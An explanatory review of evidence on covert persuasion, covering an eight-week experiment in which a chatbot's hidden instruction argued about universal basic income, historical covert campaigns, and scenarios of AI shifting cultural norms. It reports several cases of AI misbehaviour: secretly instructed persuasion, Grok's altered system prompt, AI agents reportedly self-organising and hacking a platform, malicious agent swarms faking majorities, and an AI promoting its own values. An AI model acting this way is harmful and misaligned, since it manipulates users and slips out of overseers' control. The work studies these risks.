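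In these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and a survey experiment measures only acceptance. Most people never ask a chatbot to debate a policy with them in everyday life, so a company that wanted to persuade them would have to bring up the subject itself.

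### Eight weeks with a chatbot that disagreed

Velez and colleagues tested stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips and researching economic data. Those who already used another AI system could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the service rose slightly during this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

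The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups, for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. Supporters met arguments against it, and opponents met arguments for it.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, as part of the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

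The hidden instruction told the chatbot to mention UBI only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it was relevant. Participants in all three groups could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues picked UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans don't have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. An AI company might also plausibly want to promote it as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. In a separate trial before the service launched, both of its underlying models substantially changed people's views of UBI in a single conversation.

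In the final survey, the hidden instruction had moved opinions of UBI by 0.034 SD in the intended direction. The single open conversation had moved them by 0.36 SD, roughly ten times as much. In a group of 100, a person in the middle would move up about one place with the first shift and about 14 with the second. Velez and colleagues also turned one survey question into a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The hidden instruction shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

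The stealth effect is also hard to distinguish from zero, since its margin of error runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers registered in advance that they would test only for movement in the intended direction.

### What happened to the people it reached

The 0.034 SD effect is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is averaged over everyone in the treatment group, including people with whom the chatbot never discussed UBI. Dividing the effect by the share of people the message reached gives an estimate of the effect on those people.

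Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. The average shift across everyone was 0.034 SD. If the instruction affected only the 51 in every 100 people whom the chatbot reached, they moved by an average of 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.068, presumably because they used unrounded figures.

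Limited reach roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message itself reduced it by a further factor of about five. Even the people who met the message moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, who moved by about 0.36 SD.

The message was weak partly because it was short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The chatbot also often acknowledged UBI's benefits before arguing against it. And someone who asks about a household budget and gets a sentence or two on UBI has little reason to think hard about it.

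### Few openings, and no build-up

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see universal basic income (UBI) mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page in all three groups. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even so, 40 per cent of the stealth group never saw the message, and the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

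The chatbot's effect on opinion was no larger among people who were predicted to give it more openings for persuasion. The researchers made these predictions by running each person's conversations from the first four weeks through the persuasive version of the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But that is a comparison of roughly two brief mentions with one, and its margin of error is about as large as the whole stealth effect. It gives no sign that more exposure helps, and we can't infer from it what 20 or 50 mentions would do.

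The weekly surveys showed no build-up either. Seven of them asked about UBI during the eight weeks. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear trend, and none was statistically significant. Each survey used a single question, so a very small rise could have gone undetected.

Any effect may have faded within days. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days, and 0.034 SD overall. Velez and colleagues caution that this pattern may not be causal, because people's own use of the chatbot determined which group they fell into. If it is causal, a sponsor would have to keep repeating the message to maintain a small effect. An eight-week experiment can't show whether small effects add up over years.

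### How rarely people discuss politics with Claude

UBI was easier to raise than most political issues. On the researchers' service, economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. The 2026 midterm elections were only weeks away, but just 0.7 per cent of conversations were about them.

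Velez and colleagues cite similar figures from Anthropic, which analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that users want information rather than recommendations, and look for more of it near elections.

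Anthropic's figure is higher, at 5.75 per cent, for conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. People in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each over the study. At Anthropic's rates, nearly four of those would be on some political or social subject, but only one person in three would have even one about an election. So a campaign for a candidate would have very few openings, while a campaign for a broad outlook might have many more. Users also differ widely in how often they raise these subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

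### What users noticed

Even the restrained version of stealth persuasion made the chatbot slightly less popular. The stealth group was more likely than people who had the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. All four differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Most users probably noticed little, but in a competitive market, losing a little goodwill among millions of customers could cost a company a lot of money.

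Users in the stealth group sent about as many messages as those in the other two groups and trusted the chatbot about as much. But the researchers were paying them to keep using it, so the study can't show whether paying customers would have left.

These ratings seem to conflict with the autocomplete studies, in which most users saw nothing wrong. One explanation is that participants in those studies each wrote one short piece, while the stealth group had eight weeks to notice that UBI kept coming up. The two kinds of study also report different measures, and most users can find a system balanced even when its average bias rating rises a little.

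Users do not always think less of a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, though a later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs. The chatbot's arguments were relevant to these conversations, whereas users would more easily resent a remark about UBI in a conversation about something else.

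A company could get a bigger effect by arguing harder or more often, but users would notice. Participants in the open conversation about UBI rated that chatbot 1.28 SD more biased and 1.55 SD more intent on persuading them. A model that predicts which replies users will prefer also scored the stealth replies higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

### Why the short and long experiments disagree

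The experiments differ most in how the topic came up.

| Experiment | How the topic came up | Shift towards the AI's position | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, social media (2023) | The researchers set it | 0.19 to 0.22 SD | After the writing task |
| Autocomplete, standardised testing (2026) | The researchers set it | Nearly half a point on a 5-point scale | After the writing task |
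| Chats about immoral acts (2026) | The researchers set it | 0.5 points (leniency) or 1.25 points (strictness) on a 9-point scale | Straight after each chat |
| One open conversation about UBI (2026) | The researchers set it | 0.36 SD | Straight after the chat |
| Stealth persuasion about UBI (2026) | The chatbot waited for an opening | 0.034 SD | After eight weeks |

Before the UBI study began, Velez and colleagues ran a test that falls between the short experiments and the long one. They gave the same service a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health whenever a user brought it up, then paid participants to discuss social media. This moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version of the chatbot, five times the stealth effect on UBI. The persuasion was hidden in both cases. The main differences were that people in this test had come to talk about the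 subject and the chatbot could argue at length.

Such effects can fade quickly. The social media shift had fallen to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. The comparison between 0.36 and 0.034 SD is therefore somewhat unfair to stealth persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and never checked how much of it lasted. If a third of it lasted for some weeks, as in the election experiments, it would still be about 0.12 SD, more than three times the stealth effect.

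The short experiments show reasonably well how a biased AI system can affect someone who is already discussing the subject with it, but they greatly overstate how much it could affect its users as a whole. Ordinary use of writing assistants may resemble the experiments more than ordinary use of chatbots does, because a person who writes about a political subject with autocomplete on has already raised the subject. Nobody seems to have tested a biased writing assistant over weeks of ordinary use.

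Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these persuasive systems, but finds no evidence that they are changing minds outside studies. A scarcity of opportunities to persuade people would help to explain this. But stealth persuasion might leave few traces, so the lack of evidence is less informative about it.

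None of these experiments shows that hiding the purpose made the arguments more convincing. The open conversation about UBI moved people far more than the stealth campaign did, even though they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But the open conversation was also longer and stayed on the subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The warning experiments are closer to a clean test, but their results conflict. Telling people about a bias made no difference to autocomplete users but weakened ChatGPT's arguments about economics. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Stealth persuasion has some of each, since users can read the arguments but not the instruction that produced them.

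### What the eight-week experiment could have missed

Velez and colleagues list reasons their estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high because they studied a single issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the chatbot and steered them towards economic topics, so ordinary users would probably give a chatbot fewer chances to promote the policy. A company could create more chances by pushing a general political outlook instead of one policy, but that would change answers on many subjects and make the bias easier for an outside audit to catch.

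The estimate might be too low because the researchers relied only on the system prompt. A company that controls its own model could train it to be more persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources when it searches the web. The instruction was also deliberately mild. And participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in the three states. Participants had four weeks of familiarity with the service, but some people may spend years with one assistant, and trust built up over that time might make a difference. The effect was somewhat larger among people who already trusted the service than among those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the gap could easily be chance. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one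 to see whether the effect on UBI opinions lasted, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

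## What the campaigns have in common and where they differ

The chatbot experiment measured hidden persuasion more precisely than anyone has measured the effects of a historical campaign, but it covered one issue and lasted eight weeks. The historical campaigns ran for years, and the evidence of their effects is much weaker. The table compares them.

| Case | Target | Duration | What was hidden | How long, and what exposed it | Best evidence | Measured effect | Main rival explanation |
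|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | Intellectuals, at first mainly in Western Europe | 1950–66 | The CIA's money | About 16 years, with rumours by 1953; press reports | Archives and insiders' accounts | None | Soviet conduct, such as the invasion of Hungary |
| Western radio and smuggled books | Soviet-bloc listeners and readers | Radio from 1950, covert until the early 1970s; books 1956–91 | The CIA's money | Radio about 20 years, until disclosure in the United States; books apparently until after the programme ended | Natural experiment on Radio Liberty in 1991, when its funding was public | More votes for Yeltsin; nothing for the covert years or the books | Districts with good reception may have differed in other ways |
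| Soviet AIDS story | Newspaper readers worldwide | 1983 to the late 1980s | The KGB's role | A few years; US officials exposed it, and Russia admitted it in 1992 | KGB telegrams, later surveys | None that anyone can attribute to the KGB | Earlier rumours and real medical abuses |
| Tobacco industry | Smokers, scientists and regulators | 1954–98 | The purpose of the research, later also its sponsor | About 40 years; lawsuits | Court findings, comparisons of articles | Industry-linked reviews far likelier to find passive smoking harmless; none isolated for public belief | The industry chose scientists who already agreed |
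| Economics course (open) | US federal judges | 1976–98 | Nothing officially, though many early attendees didn't know about the corporate donors | Under four years; the *Washington Post* | Each judge's rulings before and after | 16 points more votes against labour and environmental agencies (margin 3 to 29) | Judges may have applied when their views were already changing |
| Chatbot experiment | American voters using a trial service | Eight weeks in 2026 | An instruction to argue about universal basic income | The whole trial, though some users sensed a bias | Randomised trial | 0.034 SD | Chance, since the margin of error reaches zero |

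Only the last two rows and the Radio Liberty study measure a change in what the target audience thought or did, and in two of those three cases the sponsor was publicly known. The table therefore can't be used to rank the campaigns by success, but it can show which explanations fit several cases and where they fail.

### Amplifying what people already thought

Most of the historical campaigns built on existing views. The CIA paid writers who had already turned against communism, the KGB took up an existing rumour, and the tobacco companies looked for scientists with doubts. Research on Nazi Germany gives some reason to think this works better than trying to convert people. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that Nazi radio was most effective in places with a long history of strong antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts reduced support for antisemitic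 policies.

Recent experiments with AI are an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest between AI systems and human persuaders. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. One possible reason is that a chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a radio station can't do.

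The historical pattern may also reflect how sponsors recruit. A sponsor that needs writers or scientists quickly will hire people who already agree, so almost any campaign will look like amplification whether or not amplification works better.

### Trusted voices and powerful audiences

Sponsors often worked through people their audience would trust, such as professors or magazine editors. None of the historical cases compares the same message from a trusted and an untrusted source, so it is uncertain how much this helped. Trust isn't essential, at least in a long conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, both AI systems and humans changed the minds of strangers.

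The evidence is better for targeting a small group with power. According to Ash and colleagues, by the late 1990s about half of all circuit court cases had at least one judge on the panel who had taken the economics course. They also cite similar results for other officials. Utility regulators who took a finance course later set prices more in line with standard financial theory. When researchers told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors the results of policy experiments, the mayors changed their beliefs and policies.

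These officials all learned openly, and what they learned was useful in their jobs, so the results may not apply to a hidden campaign. The Congress for Cultural Freedom also aimed at an elite, but nobody has found a measurable effect. That may be partly because effects on officials are easier to measure. Courts record how judges vote, but nobody recorded what the readers of *Encounter* thought before and after they subscribed.

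Mass persuasion can work too. Ash and colleagues cite a study which found that a new school curriculum, introduced in stages in China, made students more sceptical of free markets, as the government intended. But few covert sponsors could have as much control over an audience as a government has over its schools.

### How far sponsors overstated their results

CIA officers, the Stasi and the Russian operators of Dark Clark all claimed more than the evidence supports. People who benefited from a campaign could exaggerate too. On 24 August 1991, days after the failed coup, Boris Yeltsin said on Radio Liberty that almost every family in Russia now listened to the station. The Hoover Institution contrasts this remark with a survey which found that 30 per cent of Muscovites had heard the station during the crisis.

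The tobacco industry is an exception. Its 1972 internal memo described a "holding strategy", a modest claim that fits polls showing opinion moving against the companies. The companies were spending their own money and could follow their sales, so they gained little by fooling themselves. Intelligence officers and contractors report to superiors who control the budget and often can't check the claims, so their reports deserve more suspicion than a company's private assessment of its position.

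### What exposure damaged

Exposure ruined the Congress for Cultural Freedom, and the 1998 settlement dissolved the tobacco industry's research bodies. All of these organisations had depended on looking independent. Radio Liberty was less vulnerable to exposure because listeners wanted its news whoever paid for it, and its audience grew under open funding. The AIDS story didn't need an organisation to keep it going, and it continued to circulate after the Soviet Union collapsed.

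Disclosure also mattered less when the target government already knew a good deal about the campaign. A 1967 report, described in the Wilson Center's *Cold War Broadcasting*, shows that Polish intelligence had detailed knowledge of some of Radio Free Europe's operations, including its interviews with Polish travellers. Władysław Gomułka, the party leader, was first on the report's distribution list.

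Disclosure also did not visibly change how Moscow treated Radio Liberty. According to a former Lithuanian communications minister quoted by the Cold War Radio Museum, the Soviet Union jammed the station's Russian broadcasts continuously from March 1953 to November 1988. The jamming therefore began while the CIA's role was still secret and continued after it was disclosed. The Soviet Union did not jam the BBC and Voice of America from 1963 to 1968 or from 1973 to 1980, although everyone knew which governments ran them.

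### Where secrecy helped

In most of these cases, secrecy probably did more to keep a campaign running than to make its message convincing. It let the CIA fund European socialists without a fight in Congress, and it kept publishers and couriers willing to handle banned books.

The tobacco industry's campaign is the clearest case in which secrecy probably made the message more persuasive, because hiding the funding made paid experts look independent. The AIDS story may have become more persuasive in a similar way where local newspapers carried it.

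The economics course was open about its donors and stayed oversubscribed, so the openness did it no visible harm. The chatbot experiment can't isolate the effect of secrecy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but people might react differently if they learned who had paid for a message and why.

Openness about a sponsor also doesn't protect people from false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

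### The campaigns nobody has found

Every covert campaign in the table is there because somebody exposed it. A campaign that changed a culture and stayed secret would be missing, so the known cases might give a misleading picture of how well such campaigns work.

The direction of the error depends on whether success makes exposure more or less likely. Suppose 10 out of 20 covert campaigns worked. If outsiders discovered 2 of the successes and 6 of the failures, the success rate among known campaigns would be 25%. If they discovered 6 successes and 2 failures, it would be 75%.

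The historical record could be missing both successes and failures. When a norm shifts gradually, nobody has a reason to investigate, so successful campaigns would stay hidden. But a campaign that reaches many people usually needs a large staff and attracts attention. The US government, for example, investigated the AIDS story because it had spread so far. Small failures also go unrecorded, since few historians write about a front organisation that nobody noticed.

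How these campaigns came to light suggests the bias may be limited. Reporters followed money through foundations, plaintiffs obtained company files, and communist governments left archives behind when they fell. None of these discoveries began with someone noticing that beliefs had changed, so an effective campaign could have been exposed the same way as an ineffective one.

All of these campaigns depended on paper records and on many people knowing part of the secret. We can therefore learn little from them about campaigns with a handful of staff, or about governments that have never opened their files. Even a large operation can stay secret for a long time, as the book programme did for 35 years.

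We can study only the covert campaigns that were exposed, which seriously weakens any claim about how often such campaigns succeed, how long they stay secret or how much exposure hurts them. This selection problem matters much less for the experiments, because researchers chose what to test instead of relying on leaks. An undiscovered campaign would still have to reach people and persuade them, and the experiments show how hard that can be over weeks or months. But they can't rule out a small effect that builds up over many years.

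### Could small effects add up?

Suppose a hidden campaign adds 0.034 SD every eight weeks, as in the chatbot experiment, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades over the same period. The total stops growing once the loss, *f* times the total, equals the gain of 0.034 SD, so it approaches 0.034/*f* SD.

If *f* is 0.5, the total rises from 0.034 to 0.051, then 0.060 and 0.064, and levels off near 0.07 SD. With no fading, the 65 eight-week periods in ten years would add up to about 2.2 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about second from the top. Neither figure is a forecast, but the total depends heavily on *f*.

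Persuasion usually fades, but at very different speeds. Coppock ran 18 experiments for *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017) and found that about half of the average effect remained after ten days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing, which only changes how much weight people give to things they already know. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found a more durable effect from newspaper opinion pieces. These shifted opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month.

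Three of the studies that followed people after conversations with AI show how much the results depend on the length of the follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up with participants after one month. Velez and colleagues followed participants in their trial of hidden arguments about social media for about nine weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months, usually ten. The table gives the value of *f* that would produce each result if the effect faded steadily.

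| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Implied *f* per eight weeks | Ceiling (0.034/*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | One month | 36–42% | 0.80–0.85 | About 0.04 SD |
| Velez and colleagues, social media trial | Eight weeks | About 35% | About 0.65 | About 0.05 SD |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About ten months | 14% | About 0.3 | About 0.11 SD |

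These estimates are rough. In the social media trial, the share of the effect that remained fell from about 35 per cent at eight weeks to 16 per cent at nine weeks, which is probably mostly noise. In the ten-month study, the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. That range is consistent with an *f* between about 0.2 and 0.5.

The implied *f* falls as the follow-up gets longer, which suggests that fading slows down. If opinions had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. Using a single value of *f* could therefore make a long campaign look weaker than it would be. If 14 per cent of each shift never faded, each eight-week period would leave a permanent shift of 0.005 SD. Over ten years, these would add up to about 0.3 SD, nearly as much as the immediate effect of one open conversation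 about universal basic income. Nobody has followed participants in these AI experiments for long enough to know whether any of the shift is permanent.

How long a change lasts may also depend on the type of belief. In the social media trial, the hidden arguments made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful for mental health. More than half of that change remained after eight weeks, a larger share than for the trial's overall measure. This fits Coppock's finding that the effects of information last better than those of framing, though the result comes from only one survey item.

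The calculation also assumes that each new period adds as much as the last, and most of the evidence on repetition is discouraging:

- *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested messages about climate change on 2,588 people. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did. A week later, 83 per cent of the effect of three messages remained, against 32 per cent for one, but the difference had disappeared after eight weeks.
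- *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) reviewed 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American parties. The average effect was small and faded within two weeks. Its own experiments, which Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) puts at 3,500 and more than 5,000 people, found that combining or repeating treatments made no substantial difference.
- *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) is a possible exception. Over four weeks, a chatbot that corrected false beliefs may have become more persuasive within each session. But participants became worse at judging new items without its help.

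The starting figure of 0.034 SD is also uncertain. Many people in the chatbot experiment first encountered the message in the last three weeks, so a full eight weeks at that rate might have had a larger effect. On the other hand, the estimates of *f* come mostly from long conversations about the subject, and the effect of a passing remark might fade faster.

The course for judges is the best sign that an effect can last for many years, since its estimated effect on their votes against agencies did not fade. But the judges had reason to keep using what they had learned, and the centre stayed in touch with them. A chatbot user who reads two sentences about universal basic income while planning a household budget may never have a reason to think about it again.

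## Four ways AI could shift norms slowly, tested against the evidence

The experiments don't show whether years of AI persuasion could change a culture. Writers who worry about this have described four ways it could happen. A state or movement could run a long campaign with AI agents, a company could steer a popular chatbot, an AI system could promote values of its own, or culture could drift as AI takes over cultural work. Nobody directs this drift, so it isn't a covert campaign, but it could produce the same kind of unnoticed change.

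| Scenario | Closest historical case | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| A state or movement uses AI agents | The KGB's AIDS story, which appeared in many seemingly independent places | Low cost, and accounts that stay active for years |
| A company steers its chatbot | The tobacco industry's hidden funding of experts who seemed impartial | One model that talks personally to very many people |
| An AI promotes its own values | The economics course for judges, which persuaded openly | A sponsor that takes part in every conversation itself |
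| Culture drifts without a plan | West German television, which apparently made East Germans more content with communist rule | Control of both what gets written and what people see |

### Thousands of agents in one community

The first scenario comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, vary their wording as they pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents. They would map a social network, join vulnerable communities and stay for years, gradually changing the language and symbols that members use. By posting similar opinions and liking each other's posts, they could also make a minority view look like the majority's.

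Faking a majority could work because a norm is partly a belief about other people. Someone who wrongly thinks that most of the group has changed its mind may start to conform even if no argument has persuaded them.

Schroeder and colleagues think AI would remove the limits of a human staff. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and AI agents that kept finding new audiences might spread such content more widely. But the concentration may also reflect who wanted to follow such accounts, in which case extra agents would mostly reach the same people.

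The AI-assisted operations exposed so far don't fit the definition of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that people still largely direct. By that test, the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists was not a swarm. But AI agents can organise themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents found each other, set up a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

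Those agents were trying to do better on very hard tasks, not to win over a community. The weakest step in this scenario is the last, from talking to a community for years to changing what its members expect of each other. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and mention trends that might reduce them, such as people moving to smaller groups and relying more on verified news outlets.

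### One line in a system prompt

Steering a chatbot takes far less organisation. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. After that, Grok began making unprompted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The claims lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Quartz reported that when a user asked about a baseball pitcher's salary, Grok partly answered, then commented on racial violence in South Africa. When the user objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. By the next morning xAI had removed nearly all of these replies.

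xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got round the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok itself told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim, as Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence of who gave them. But xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, after further changes to its instructions, Grok started producing antisemitic posts, the subject of Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

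The May episode shows that one edit can change a chatbot's answers to everyone at once, and that users quickly notice a crude edit. It doesn't show that the answers persuaded anyone, because nobody seems to have measured whether readers' opinions changed.

One of xAI's remedies was to publish Grok's system prompts, according to SpaceDaily. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues later found a subtler slant by using those prompts to recreate X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026). They ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it, while for pro-life posts more than half supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with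 an uncertainty range of 9 to 38.

The researchers traced the gap to one guideline, which instructed Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the slant was no longer statistically significant. The line doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended the result. But a company could use a similarly general instruction to create a slant on purpose, and outsiders who read it would struggle to tell whether the slant was intended. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that European Union law currently allows such biases.

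It is much less certain that slanted answers would change beliefs over the years. In the eight-week stealth experiment, few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to mention its subject. A feature that explains posts has more chances, because the user has already opened a post on the subject, such as abortion. Nobody appears to have tested how months of such explanations affect a reader's views.

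### An AI with values of its own

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace suggests that an AI with unusual goals could promote them without seizing power. Much of the discussion of dangerous AI assumes that such a system would hide its goals until it was strong enough to take over. But people's tastes and customs change all the time, even if their deepest values don't, so an AI that talked to billions of people could promote its own preferences by taking them for granted, implying that elites share them, or arguing for them openly.

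Grace imagines an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo with those features and attach it to an idea that was likely to catch on. This would give the AI only partial influence, but controlling 1 per cent of the world might be worth roughly 1 per cent of the future, and an AI would be much more likely to achieve that than a complete takeover.

For this to change a culture, the AI would need stable preferences that it pursued across millions of separate conversations. Later models would need the same preferences, or the campaign would end when the company replaced the model. Guilbeault and colleagues describe research that makes such a transfer conceivable. A model with a particular preference passed it on to another model trained only on the first model's output in an unrelated domain, such as sequences of numbers. This happened even after researchers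 had filtered every reference to the preference out of that output.

That research doesn't show that any AI has deliberately tried to pass on its values. An earlier step in the argument is the weakest, because Grace offers no evidence that an AI system has lasting cultural aims and would choose to pursue them this way. Grace also admits to not having thought the idea through.

If such an AI did exist, its developer might well catch it, since Grace expects it to be much more visible than one lying in wait. It might also do no harm if people's symbols gradually came to satisfy its odd tastes. But Grace thinks people could instead lose most of what they value before any AI could take over the world.

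### Drift without a planner

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that culture could slip out of human control without anyone wanting it to. They treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed people to spread it, so customs that badly damaged the communities practising them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could create, spread and select culture, harmful customs might survive without people to spread them.

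Each step could be attractive at the time, as people turned to AI for cheap entertainment, patient teaching and affection. Its output would enter the training data of later models, and culture might change too quickly for societies to develop defences. The outcome might not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

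Sahoo (2026) extends this argument in *Memetic Capture*, claiming that AI would replace people in making culture, in deciding what spreads, and in the conversations through which people work out their values. Recommendation algorithms already determine much of what people see, but they don't usually produce it.

Both papers use the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and models from other companies slipped easily into the same persona. Sahoo says that the AI training loop, rather than humans, spread Sydney. But Sahoo also says that users drew the persona out and made it famous, and Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually modify their models to prevent it. So Sydney is also an example of people noticing an unwanted pattern and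 suppressing it.

The claim that AI-made culture would stop serving people is the least supported part of the drift argument. As long as people choose what to read and watch, that culture has to appeal to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that appealing things can still be harmful, and that AI could discover and exploit human weaknesses faster than earlier technology did. This is plausible, but neither paper measures a culture moving away from its members' interests because of AI.

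Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out how people interpret new technology, form movements against it and resist pressure, sometimes before it has arrived. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss public criticism, content moderation and the defences societies acquire through experience, but think AI could outpace them. People can only resist a change they recognise as bad, so the disagreement depends largely on whether they would recognise a gradual one.

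### Would anyone notice?

Sahoo argues that cultural loss keeps people from noticing it, because they judge cultural change by values that culture itself has shaped. People know when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But if AI gradually altered their values, they would want different things and wouldn't feel that they had lost anything. Boycotts and elections would be little protection, because nobody would see a reason to use them.

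This is partly right. Nobody discovered any of the historical campaigns by noticing that beliefs had changed. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite an experiment in which repeated interaction with AI turned small errors of judgement into larger biases, and participants didn't realise that the AI had contributed. But people can fail to notice what caused a change without approving of the result, and those participants might well have objected if someone had told them.

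The argument also applies to any deep change in values, including changes that most people now welcome, because each looks acceptable by the standards it creates. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. People's satisfaction with a new norm therefore doesn't show that the change was good or that AI has captured them. Treating their satisfaction as a symptom of capture makes the claim of capture impossible to disprove.

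A change in norms could be completely hidden only if everyone's standards changed together. If people gradually came to prefer AI companions to friends and saw nothing wrong with it, older people, people in other countries and people who rarely used AI might still hold the old standard and could object. Fewer people would keep the old standard if the same few models served every country and age group. People could also still compare how different ways of life affected health, since illness and early death would remain bad by almost any standard.

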